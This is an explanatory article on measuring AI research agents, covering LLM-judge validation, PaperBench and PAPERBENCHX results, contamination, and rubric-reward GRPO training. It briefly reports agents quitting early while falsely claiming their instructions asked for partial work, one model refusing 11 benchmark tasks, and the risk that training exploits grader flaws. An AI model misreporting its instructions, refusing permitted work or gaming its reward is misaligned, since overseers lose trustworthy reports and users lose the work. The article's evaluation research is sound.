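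4. **Report false passes and false fails separately.** Give both rates for each leaf type, along with precision, recall and F1. Then calculate every submission's score twice, once from the human grades and once from the judge's, using the rubric's real weights. The average difference shows the bias, and the spread of the differences shows how far a single score can be wrong.

5. **Plant faults.** *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark on financial spreadsheets, describes a good way to do this. For each of 109 criteria, the researchers prepared one example that clearly met the criterion and one with a deliberate violation that was not trivially easy to detect. The judge graded all 218 examples three times and was right in 98.2% of its verdicts. Eleven of its 12 mistakes were violations that it missed, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden a lenient tendency. The researchers also tested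 the judge on real attempts by agents, which are messier. For a replication rubric with hundreds of leaves, a team could start with the most heavily weighted ones and include some submissions written to look better than they are.

6. **Repeat the grading.** Run the judge at least three times on the same files, and run a second judge from a different company. Where they disagree, a person should look at the leaf. Where they agree, the human grades from the second step are still the only evidence that they are right.

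7. **Keep some human grades back.** A team that adjusts the judge's prompt until it matches the experts will overestimate its accuracy on those leaves. The final figures should come from submissions that nobody used for the adjustments. The team should then fix the model version, prompt, file selection and reasoning setting, and repeat the check whenever one of them changes or when the agents become much stronger than those in the sample.

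## Reading a replication score

Even if the judge graded every leaf correctly, the same replication score could describe very different work. An agent that scores 21% might have reproduced a fifth of a paper's findings, or it might have written a fair amount of correct-looking code and reproduced almost nothing. The first PaperBench results were close to the second case.

In early 2025, Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each of the 20 papers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four scored 6.0% or less. Newer models have since replaced all six, but the published breakdown still helps explain what goes into such an average. The table includes some of the follow-up runs and a group of human participants.

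| | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| People, best of three, 3 papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

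Claude's three partial scores combine to about 21% only if Code Development leaves carry more than half of the weight. Execution and Result Match leaves therefore contributed at most about one percentage point, and the other 20 came from code that looked right to the judge.

The models' ranking also depends on the type of leaf. In the main experiment, o1 scored three times as high as Claude on Execution leaves, so a reader who cared only about whether the experiments ran would have ranked o1 first.

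### Agent software and repeated runs

BasicAgent and IterativeAgent are scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and controls when it stops. BasicAgent let the model end its own attempt. Every model except Claude often stopped early, saying that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Many wrongly claimed that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

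Starace and colleagues then built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and keeps asking the model for just the next step. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so the two leading models swapped ranks even though the papers, rubrics and judge were the same. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's reasoning models, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if they had removed BasicAgent's option to stop and changed nothing else. A replication score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. Tripling o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 mattered much less, adding only 1.6 points.

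Scores on a single paper also vary a lot from run to run. Claude's three attempts at *BBox-Adapter* scored 13.5%, 18.5% and 0%. The highest score in the published tables of individual runs is 68.0%, by o3-mini in IterativeAgent, on a paper about statistical inference with diffusion models. o3-mini's other two attempts at that paper scored 54.2% and 14.4%. Its average over all 20 papers was 8.5%. Starace and colleagues recommend running each agent several times.

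They give Claude's 21.0% a standard error of 0.8 points. That figure covers repeated runs on the same 20 papers. It does not cover the choice of papers, and Claude's average on individual papers ranged from 5.4% to 41.4%. With a spread that wide, a different sample of 20 similar papers would typically move the average by about 2 points. (The published per-paper figures for Claude average 19.8%, slightly below the headline.)

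### The human baseline

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one, and collected three independent attempts to replicate each of four papers. The participants worked part-time, mostly with the same type of graphics processor as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks.

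One of these attempts ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The 48 hours, taken from timesheets, include time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended.

The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their score is the best of three attempts and o1's appears to be an average of three. Counting only the best attempt can add several points. Claude's average would have risen from 19.8% to 25.3% if Starace and colleagues had counted only its best run on each paper.

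The result also depends on when the comparison stops. o1 was ahead in the early hours, when the participants were presumably still reading the paper, but its score barely rose after the first hour. The participants overtook it after 24 hours. A six-hour limit would have made o1 look better at replicating papers than people with doctoral training.

The best human attempts scored only 8.9% on Result Match leaves. Starace and colleagues expect a replication to take an expert at least several days, so 48 hours was probably too short to finish many of the experiments. This makes 41.4% a poor measure of "human level". A few capable people achieved it on three papers in limited time, and an agent that scores higher on a different set of papers is not necessarily better than they are.

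### Code-only scores

On PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper code-only variant, o1 scored 43.4% with IterativeAgent, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The score is higher because the variant leaves out the parts on which o1 scored close to zero, not because o1 was better at replication.

Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results on the two versions:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 percentage points

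For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line predicts a full score of 24.5%, almost exactly o1's average. The line is much less useful for predicting a single result, because the correlation is only 0.48. Its square is 0.23, so differences in the Code-Dev score account for about 23% of the variation in the full score. Two submissions with equally good code can get very different full scores if one runs and the other crashes immediately.

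Much of the later work reports Code-Dev scores, often on fewer papers. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests giving agents a library of techniques and working code, which a language model extracts from related papers and their repositories. The researchers excluded every repository on PaperBench's blacklists. They used five of PaperBench's 20 papers, an o3-mini judge and the best of three runs.

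Their highest average was 60.34%, for DeepSeek-R1 with the library and PaperCoder, a scaffold designed for turning papers into code. R1 had scored 6.0% in PaperBench's main experiment. The higher score involved a new scaffold, the library, a smaller set of papers, a code-only rubric and the selection of the best run, and nobody could tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

The study's own comparisons are more informative because they change one thing at a time. Without the library, o3-mini averaged 17.89% in BasicAgent, 24.60% in IterativeAgent and 42.31% in PaperCoder, so the choice of scaffold more than doubled its score. However, with only five papers, one unusual result can strongly affect the average. Adding the library to BasicAgent raised o3-mini's average by 6.68 points, but most of this came from one paper, where the score rose by 24.26 points, while the average gain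 on the other four was 2.3 points.

The scores below all come from o3-mini judges, but they still measure different things.

| System | Score | Papers | Leaves graded | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 20 | All | Average |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 20 | All | Average |
| People | 41.4% | 3 | All | Best of three |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.4% | 20 | Code only | Average |
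| DeepSeek-R1, PaperCoder and library | 60.34% | 5 | Code only | Best of three |

Changing the judge would add another difference. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, for example, used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Comparing an agent from 2026 with one from 2025 would require grading both sets of submissions with the same judge.

AI companies' own reports may not provide a continuous series of scores either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, published in December 2025, listed PaperBench among the tests of AI self-improvement. The card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, lists other tests under that heading, including finding 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, speeding up the training of a small language model, and improving existing models within five hours. Several of these have a numerical target, such as training time, so they need less judgement to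 score than a replication does. They also cover narrower pieces of work.

### Partial credit and complete replications

Scores on *PAPERBENCHX*, published in October 2026, are much higher than the early PaperBench scores. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because *PAPERBENCHX* uses narrower tasks and a different judge. Its main advantage here is that it reports partial credit and complete reproductions side by side.

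OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score, 59.08%. It exceeded the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on 13 of the 93 tasks, so its average on the other 80 must have been between 52% and 54%. The agent typically got about halfway through a reproduction, so the 59% mean should not be read as reproducing about six papers in ten.

A model with a higher mean score does not always complete more reproductions. Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each completed seven tasks, although their means ranged from 52.52% down to 40.78%. Completion counts therefore give a laboratory that wants finished reproductions little reason to prefer any of the four. A laboratory that plans to have a scientist correct the agent's work might prefer a model with a higher mean.

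Most of the missing credit was for Validation, the leaves that check whether the results support the paper's claim. Averaged over the ten systems, scores were 62.73% for Modeling, 61.83% for Execution and 42.91% for Validation. Of the systems' 930 outcomes, 304 scored at least 80% on both Modeling and Execution. Those 304 averaged 58.37% on Validation and only 53 of them passed the 90% threshold, so agents that had apparently built and run the right experiment still usually failed to reproduce the finding.

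One task requires two versions of a smartphone antenna system with eight elements. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both ran real electromagnetic simulations and matched some of the paper's secondary measurements, such as how well the elements were isolated from each other. Neither reproduced the main result, which was how efficiently four of the elements accept power at the intended frequencies. GPT-6 Astra also recorded one critical length as a parameter but didn't use it in the simulated antenna. The partial credit fairly reflects the agents' work, but an engineer would have learned little from either submission about whether the published design performs as claimed.

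The 90% threshold is also flawed, because a submission can pass while missing leaves worth almost a tenth of the weight, and one that scores exactly 90% fails. Still, the threshold shows whether a submission completed nearly all of a task, which the mean doesn't. No system passed it on 71 tasks, and narrow misses can't easily explain that many failures.

The order of the top two systems is less certain than the gap between partial and complete success. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 58.17%, less than a point behind GPT-6 Astra, and completed 12 tasks while Astra completed 13. Each system has only one outcome per task, so the results do not show how much a second run would change the scores. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also one of the ten systems and, like Astra, an OpenAI model. Even a slight bias toward OpenAI's models could determine which system ranks first.

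Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks. The evaluators substituted Opus 5's submissions for those tasks, so Fable 5.1's published score partly reflects Opus 5's work. The two OpenAI models used the Codex scaffold, and the other eight models used Claude Code.

An average over 93 tasks also depends on the mix of subjects. The ten systems averaged 84.32% in computational materials science and 34.05% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. Four of the tasks are in materials science and 14 are in integrated photonics. The same agents would get a different overall average on a benchmark with those proportions reversed.

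### Papers and code that models may have seen

The original code for almost all of PaperBench's 20 papers is online. The blacklist keeps agents away from it during an attempt, but cannot remove what a model learned from it in training. This is contamination, in which a model scores higher because it has seen the answer, or something close to it, before the test.

In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought contamination had probably not affected their results, because the papers were so recent, but they warned that it could inflate the scores of later models. The papers date from 2024, so the training data of current models could by now include their code. It could also include the rubrics, which are part of the released benchmark, and a model trained on them might know the rubric even if it is hidden during the attempt.

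The original repositories are often incomplete and have no reproduce.sh, so a model that remembered one perfectly would still have work to do. Memory would probably help most with Code Development leaves, where agents already earn most of their credit, so a high Code-Dev score from a recent model is especially hard to interpret. An evaluator could measure the effect by writing rubrics for a few papers that appeared after the model's training and comparing its scores on those with its scores on the original 20.

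*PAPERBENCHX* has published one task from each of its 12 research areas and keeps the other 81 hidden. This protects most of the rubrics and reference workflows. But the source papers are public, and some date from 2018 or earlier, so a model may still have been trained on descriptions of the method or on related code. If future models improve much faster on the 12 public tasks than on the hidden ones, contamination would be a likely reason.

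### Asking the authors to review the research

Unpublished papers offer stronger protection. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. An agent received each paper's central research question, but not the paper or its findings, and had to produce its own publishable paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

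The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for graphics processors. They completed all the engineering without human help. The authors nonetheless clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

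The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed hypotheses much like the original authors', then rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their findings but kept the same design. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, much like the PaperBench agents that stopped early. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex had similar results.

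A detailed rubric could have given these projects a respectable score because the code existed, the experiments ran, and the papers reported results. But the projects were judged on whether they answered the research question, and combining leaf scores for separate pieces of engineering does not measure that. Replication avoids much of this difficulty because the published paper has already settled which question to ask and which experiments to run. A high replication score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do the original research.

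Author review has weaknesses that a rubric reduces. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, because each review takes an expert days. But a replication benchmark could use author review on a small scale. The author who approved a paper's rubric could read a few complete submissions, without seeing their scores, and decide whether each one replicates the paper's main finding. If the author rejected a submission that scored 80% and accepted one that scored 60%, the rubric's weights would need to change.

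## Extracting rubrics for research plans from papers

A training set needs thousands of research goals, because a model trained on only 20 would mostly learn those 20. Goel and colleagues use 6,872 for machine learning alone, each with its own rubric. PaperBench's rubrics took roughly 50 hours each, and at that rate one person would need about 170 years of full-time work to write them all. Recruiting authors to help would also be hard, since fewer than half of those OpenAI approached agreed.

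Goel and colleagues therefore have language models extract both the goals and the rubrics from published papers. A paper already describes a problem somebody faced, the constraints they worked under and how they dealt with them. No person reviews a rubric before it goes into the dataset, but experts checked a sample afterwards.

### From a paper to ten items

The pipeline uses two models. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick writes the material, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet decides what to keep. For each paper of up to 15,000 words, they go through five steps:

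1. Llama reads the paper and describes up to three insights, meaning ideas or ways of reasoning that it had not met before. It can also return none.
2. For each insight, Llama writes a research goal. This describes the situation the paper's authors were in when they needed the insight, without hinting at the solution. Llama also writes 15 candidate rubric items.
3. Llama writes a reference solution of at most 750 words, which summarises how the paper solved the problem. It has the paper and the rubric items in front of it.
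4. Claude checks the goal and the items against a list of rules and removes five items, partly to reduce overlap.
5. Claude grades the reference solution as if it were any other plan. The sample with the best average score for its goal, items and solution represents the paper in the dataset.

The instructions for the second step are meant to keep the items fair to other approaches. Llama must not write items about final results, which nobody can know from a plan, or about minor details of the paper's solution, because other solutions may also be valid. It should include requirements that are important but easy to miss.

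The fifth step tests the whole sample at once. A low grade for the reference solution could mean that the goal was too loose, the rubric items were too strict or ambiguous, or the summary was poor. The filtering reduced 63,460 candidate samples to 22,037, though Goel and colleagues found that it made little difference to a model trained on the filtered samples.

They call the dataset ResearchPlanGen. It covers three domains:

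| Domain | Source papers | Training goals | Test goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023 and 2024 and at ICLR 2025, another leading conference | 6,872 | 685 |
| arXiv | Preprints in eight subjects, including physics, economics and mathematics | 6,573 | 1,496 |
| Medicine | Peer-reviewed, open-access papers from after March 2023 | About 7,300, including test goals | |

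The medical figure is the number of samples left after filtering. It is approximate, because the same count for the other two domains is lower than their training and test sets combined. The arXiv test goals come from papers from August and September 2025, after the models in the study were released, so those models could not have trained on the papers.

### Seven guidelines for every item

One item in the tool-documentation rubric requires the framework to be fully automated. A plan could appear to satisfy it with a single sentence claiming that it is. The seven general guidelines, which apply to the relevant part of the plan, are meant to prevent this:

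1. It handles everything the item requires, although it may use different examples from those the item lists.
2. It explains in specific terms how to carry out the step.
3. It has no overlooked flaws that would stop it from satisfying the item.
4. It gives convincing reasons for the choice, for example over a simpler solution.
5. It is efficient, so no cheaper or easier approach would work equally well.
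6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

Goel and colleagues based these on common faults in research ideas written by language models and on rubric benchmarks such as HealthBench, which covers medical questions. The grader lists the plan's weaknesses first, because the smaller models that the team could run itself otherwise graded too leniently.

An item counts only if the grader finds no violations of any of the seven guidelines, which pushes scores down. If a plan met each guideline 82% of the time and the failures were independent, it would satisfy only about a quarter of its items (0.82⁷ ≈ 0.25). The actual effect is weaker because violations tend to occur together, since a plan that ignores an item usually breaks several guidelines at once.

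Graders also apply some guidelines more consistently than others. Goel and colleagues measured agreement among GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was between 0.57 and 0.63 on whether a plan handled everything in an item, but only about 0.20 to 0.35 on overlooked flaws and on the quality of the reasons. So a veto often depends on a question that another strong model would have answered differently.

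### Differences from a replication tree

Every item in a ResearchPlanGen rubric is worth a tenth of the score, so a plan loses as much for omitting a minor feature as for omitting its central method.

The items are also not nested, so a reviewer cannot look for gaps by checking whether a node's children together cover everything the node requires. A plan could satisfy all ten items without being a good plan.

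The largest difference is that the grader has no results to read. Under the third guideline, it must predict whether the step in each item would work. Each verdict also combines the item's own requirement with seven other questions, so Aich and colleagues would call it non-atomic. However, the list of violations shows which questions caused a failure.

*PaperGym* describes a dataset that uses the same seven guidelines but penalizes violations less heavily. Its grader scores the ten specific criteria, then applies each guideline once to the whole plan. The specific criteria make up 70% of the score and the guidelines 30%. A plan that met every criterion but was needlessly expensive would lose about 4 points. Under the ResearchPlanGen rule, the same plan would score zero if the expense affected every item.

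### The tool-documentation rubric, item by item

Goel and colleagues publish Claude's grading of a plan that Qwen3-30B wrote for the tool-documentation goal before they trained the model. Qwen proposed to log language models' calls to each tool and look for places where the documentation does not match what happened. Another language model would then write corrections, which would have to pass automatic tests.

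| Item (shortened) | Stated in the goal? | Guidelines violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully automated | Yes | None |
| 2. Updates documentation repeatedly, using feedback | Yes | None |
| 3. Corrects inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate documentation | Yes | None |
| 4. Scales to many tools without using far more resources | Yes | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5. Keeps up as tools change | Yes | None |
| 6. Learns by trial and error | No | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
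| 7. Explores a wide variety of uses | No | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 8. Decides when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions | No | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 9. Handles complex parameters, combinations and errors | No | 1, 2, 3 |
| 10. Works with various language models | No | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The plan scored 40%. It satisfied four of the five items that restate the goal and none of the other five. If Claude had awarded a point for every guideline met, the plan would have received 47 of 70 points, or 67%, so the veto rule lowered its score by 27 percentage points.

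The fourth item shows how Claude applied the guidelines. Qwen wrote that the framework would scale to hundreds of tools. Claude judged that the plan addressed the requirement but gave too little detail on how to save resources, and that constant monitoring might use a lot of resources.

GPT-5-Thinking was stricter and marked only two items as satisfied. It failed the plan even on full automation, because Qwen wrote that the framework needed no human annotation but included a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. GPT-5-Thinking accepted that the framework would run automatically, but failed the item because the inconsistency violates the seventh guideline. Claude missed this contradiction, which is real, although a researcher could fix it by deleting a few words from the plan.

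The items that are not in the goal very probably come from a method called DRAFT. According to *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026), DRAFT gathers experience with a tool, learns from it and rewrites the tool's documentation, and the last letters of its name stand for "Feedback and Trials". *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes its rule for when to stop revising, which varies by tool. These features correspond closely to items 6 and 8.

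A good plan might reasonably skip trial and error. DRAFT needs to run the tools, and the researchers who compared it with their own method had to give it recorded calls for tools that could not be run. Qwen's plan relies on logs of ordinary use, so it would not need to make trial calls to a tool that sends emails or charges a credit card. The disadvantage is that it could miss rare errors that nobody had triggered yet. But the rubric counts this trade-off as an omission and deducts 20 points, ten for the lack of trial and error and ten for the lack of varied exploration.

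### Expert ratings and the reference solutions

As part of a larger study comparing plans, 25 machine-learning experts rated the rubrics for 100 test goals, with three experts for each goal. They scored every rubric item from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that a plan could not be good without the item, a 4 that the item was probably necessary, and a 3 that it was a design choice that a good plan might replace with something else. The average score was 4.3, and 84% of the items scored at least 4.

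This is a good result for rubrics that no person had edited, but a good plan could still skip 16% of the items, or between one and two per rubric. The experts rated items one at a time, so their ratings don't show whether a rubric left out something important. The result also applies only to machine learning, and nobody has asked doctors whether the medical rubrics are equally sound.

The reference solutions did much worse, satisfying only 24.1% of the rubric items when Claude 4 Sonnet graded them on a validation set of machine-learning goals. A model wrote them as summaries of the published solutions. It had both the paper and the rubric, and was told to address every item.

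Goel and colleagues blame Llama's summaries, which they found were vague and left out many important details and reasons. The word limit may have contributed, since 750 words for ten items leaves 75 words for each to explain what to do, how and why.

Claude's strictness is probably another cause. On the plans in the expert study, Claude passed only 31% to 34% of the items that most experts judged satisfied, and it failed 96% to 98% of those they judged unsatisfied. If the same rates held for the reference solutions, a score of 24.1% from Claude would correspond to a score of 67% to 75% from the experts. This estimate is rough because the reference solutions are a different kind of text from the plans. The experts' figure may also be too high, because they tended to pass items that a plan addressed imperfectly, despite instructions to be strict.

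A more troubling possibility is that some items require things that the original researchers never did, or did without giving reasons. The expert ratings do not rule this out, because the experts judged whether an item was necessary, not whether it came from the paper. Someone could test this by giving the grader the paper's full description of its method instead of Llama's summary. If the score remained low, the problem would be the items or the grader.

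A plan that scores 30% is not necessarily poor, since the summaries of published work scored less. Their low scores also matter for grading, because the grader receives the reference solution as an example. The prompt describes this solution as "written by an expert", although Llama wrote it, but adds that a plan may make different choices if they are valid and well supported.

### Criteria that restate the question

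*PaperGym* mainly criticizes existing datasets for drawing the question and the criteria from the same parts of a paper. The criteria then often repeat the question, so a model could earn part of its reward by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* calls this criterion leakage and measures it as the share of criteria that can be inferred from the question alone.

The measurement takes one call to DeepSeek-V4-Flash per question. The prompt contains the question and all of its criteria, and the model labels each criterion yes or no for whether it "can be directly inferred from the question alone". The leakage rate is the share of yes labels.

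| Dataset | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| ResearchPlanGen, arXiv | 34.10% |
| ResearchPlanGen, machine learning | 31.29% |
| ResearchQA (scholarly questions in 75 fields) | 19.22% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.39% |
| HealthBench | 11.90% |
| PaperGym-Design | 4.97% |
| PaperGym-Innov | 4.71% |
| PaperGym-20k | 3.73% |

The last three are the new datasets. PaperGym-20k is the training set, with about half of its questions from computer science and a quarter each from physics and economics. PaperGym-Innov tests how well a model proposes a method, and PaperGym-Design tests how well it designs experiments for a given method. Both test sets use papers released after January 2026.

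To reduce leakage, the *PaperGym* pipeline first divides each paper into its research goal, background, method and experimental design. A large Qwen model extracts the relevant passages from every section and merges them into one summary for each part. It then writes the question from only the goal and background, and a reference answer from the method and experiments, without numerical results.

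DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes two lists of ten criteria, one from the question alone and the other from the question and the reference answer. It removes duplicates, ranks the rest by their importance to the reference answer and keeps the top ten. In a sample of 1,000 questions, 64% of the criteria concerned the method and 36% the experiments. ResearchPlanGen does not divide its criteria this way, and *PaperGym* argues that ResearchPlanGen's specific items cover almost nothing but the method.

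The difference in leakage is large, but the measurement has weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and ranked the PaperGym criteria and then judged whether they leaked, so it may have judged its own criteria too leniently. The judging prompt also does not define "directly inferred". The tool-documentation goal states scalability outright, but a competent reader could only guess from it that the framework should work with more than one language model, and the prompt does not specify whether such a guess counts. A few hundred human judgements on the same criteria would show how far to trust the rates.

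Restating the question is also not always a fault in a rubric item. Goel and colleagues want to know whether a plan respects the researcher's constraints, and they report that language models often fail to follow all of them. A rubric must include some of the stated constraints to detect this. If the grader applies the guidelines properly, a plan can't satisfy a ResearchPlanGen item with a paraphrase alone, as Qwen's unsupported claim about scalability showed. But a lenient grader might accept a paraphrase, which would make the leaked items the easiest to exploit.

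Leakage weakens the expert ratings because an item that repeats a stated requirement is necessary almost by definition. Experts considered 84% of the items in the machine-learning set necessary. If those included all of the leaked items, experts considered only about 77% of the remaining items necessary. The lower figure is a better guide to how well a model can work out requirements that the goal does not state.

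It is also unclear whether criteria that are harder to infer are more useful for training. In one *PaperGym* comparison, a small model trained with criteria written from the question alone scored slightly higher than one trained with criteria written from the reference answer, although combining the two kinds of criteria worked best.

### Grading a different plan by one paper's choices

In these datasets, a criterion that nobody can infer from the question usually comes from the choices made in one paper. Reducing leakage therefore risks penalising plans that make different choices.

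One economics question in *PaperGym* concerns deaths of children under five in the D-8, a group of eight developing countries. The question presents income inequality as a critical but underexplored cause. Yet the first criterion requires the plan to identify education investment and economic stability as the main drivers of lower mortality. A researcher who followed the question and designed a careful study of inequality would fail this criterion. The criterion also requires a conclusion, which a plan should not state before the data have been analyzed.

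Other criteria are suitable for judging only one method. For a question about combining statistical models with neural networks to analyse financial data, a plan must split the data into at least three components according to how stable they are. For one about jumping robots with flexible spines, it must use a particular kind of optimisation to choose the spring's stiffness and length together with the robot's movements. A plan could solve either problem differently. Some criteria allow more choice, such as one on Alzheimer's disease that accepts any imaging technique that works without added dyes or labels, and lists three examples.

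*PaperGym*'s grading instructions add to the problem by requiring a zero for any answer that lacks specific technical details from the reference answer, whereas the ResearchPlanGen grader may accept different design choices. This may partly explain why strong models score so low on the new test sets. GPT-5.1 scored 61.66% on the machine-learning part of ResearchPlanGen but only 36.59% on PaperGym-Innov and 34.11% on PaperGym-Design. The lower scores could mean either that the new criteria test deeper planning ability or that GPT-5.1 proposed sensible methods that the papers did not use.

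*IdeaAnchor* (2026), which is about training models to develop research ideas from earlier literature, takes the opposite approach. It instructs the rubric writer to base the criteria on gaps in earlier work rather than on the reference proposal's method, so that a plan with a completely different method can still get full marks. For example, a criterion may require a plan to address the problem of encoding the input, but not to use Fourier features, which are one way to encode it.

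Under this rule, the tool-documentation rubric would still require a sensible way to decide when to stop editing, but not a comparison of consecutive versions. The broader item seems better, because a framework could just as well stop when models no longer make mistakes with the tool. But broad criteria are easier to guess from the question and easier to satisfy with general statements, so they depend more on a strict grader.

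Researchers could test whether extracted rubrics are fair with pairs of papers that solve the same problem in different ways. They would write up each paper's method as a plan, then grade each plan with both papers' rubrics. If experts considered both plans sound but each scored far lower on the other paper's rubric than on its own, the rubrics would be favoring plans that resemble the source paper.

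## Training a model on rubric rewards

Once each research goal has a rubric, Goel and colleagues use the grades to train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several plans for the same goal and learns from the differences between their rewards.

A language model writes a plan one token at a time. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities to make good plans more likely. The score alone can't settle which plans are good, because 0.5 might be excellent for a hard goal and poor for an easy one. Some methods train a second network to predict what score to expect. GRPO uses the other plans in the group as the standard instead:

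advantage = (plan's reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes every token in a plan more probable if the plan's advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative. GRPO also limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

### A grader that can see the rubric

In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, writes eight plans for each goal. A copy of the model, frozen before training, grades them using the ten rubric items, the seven general guidelines and the reference solution. The planner, which is the copy being trained, receives only the goal.

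A model can improve by training on grades it gives itself because grading a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan. For the goal about tool documentation, the planner has to realise that the framework needs a rule for when to stop editing, and then design one. The grader reads in the rubric that a stopping rule is required, so it only has to find the rule in the plan and assess it. The rubric contains what the paper's authors learned by doing the research, which gives the grader information about the problem that the planner lacks.

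This advantage is smaller for the general guidelines. No rubric item states whether a step is needlessly expensive, so the grader has little more information on that question than the planner had.

Although the planner never sees a rubric, it learns what rubrics tend to require from its rewards over thousands of goals. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training mostly draws out the model's existing planning ability, and that teaching new skills may take other methods.

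### One group of eight plans

The reward for a plan is:

reward = satisfied rubric items ÷ all rubric items − 1 if the plan breaks the format

A plan breaks the format if it exceeds 750 words or lacks the tags that mark where it begins and ends. The model may reason at any length before it writes the plan. Goel and colleagues added the word limit after early runs in which plans grew much longer. A longer plan has more chances to cover each rubric item, and language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers.

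The penalty is large enough that a plan that breaks the format can never score higher than one that follows it. Even if it satisfied all ten items, its reward would be 0.

Suppose eight plans satisfy 30%, 40%, 40%, 50%, 50%, 60%, 60% and 70% of the items. Their rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.122, so the best plan has an advantage of (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.122 = +1.63. If that plan were 800 words long, its reward would be −0.3. The group's mean would fall to 0.375 and its standard deviation would rise to 0.273, which would change every plan's advantage.

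| Share of items satisfied | Advantage if all plans keep to the limit | Advantage if the best plan is too long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.63 | −0.28 |
| 0.4 (two plans) | −0.82 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 (two plans) | 0 | +0.46 |
| 0.6 (two plans) | +0.82 | +0.83 |
| 0.7 | +1.63 | −2.48 |

The second group gives the model a strong training signal about length and a muddled one about planning. The two plans that satisfied only 40% of the items now have a slightly positive advantage, so the update makes them a little more likely. Such groups should be rare, because the untrained model already kept to the format more than 99% of the time.

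Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If seven plans score 0.5 and one scores 0.6, the single extra item gives that plan an advantage of +2.65, more than the best plan received in the first group. If the grader passed that item by mistake, the error would have a large influence on the update. If all eight plans score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that goal.

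### Removing one part of the method at a time

Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways to find out which parts of the method matter. Claude 4 Sonnet then graded the plans that the trained models wrote for a validation set of machine-learning goals. The researchers also tested a KL penalty, a common addition to GRPO that penalizes the model as its probabilities move away from their starting values.

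| Training of the 4B model | Grader during training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | None | 3.4% |
| Rubric rewards with KL penalty | 4B | 21.7% |
| Rubric rewards with KL penalty | 30B | 23.3% |
| Full method, without KL penalty | 30B | 29.7% |
| Full method without specific rubrics | 30B | 20.9% |
| Full method without general guidelines | 30B | 19.8% |
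| Full method without filtering the data | 30B | 28.8% |

In the third row, the only one where the 4B model was trained on its own grades, its score still rose by almost ten points. Training on the 30B model's grades worked somewhat better. Removing the KL penalty added another 6.4 points, a large gain from a setting unrelated to rubrics. Without the penalty, the model is also freer to exploit the grader's flaws. Goel and colleagues read some of the plans and found no noticeable signs of this in the 4B run.

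Removing either layer of the grading lowered performance by about nine or ten points. The grader had only the seven guidelines to apply when the specific rubrics were removed, and it judged only whether the plan addressed each rubric item when the guidelines were removed.

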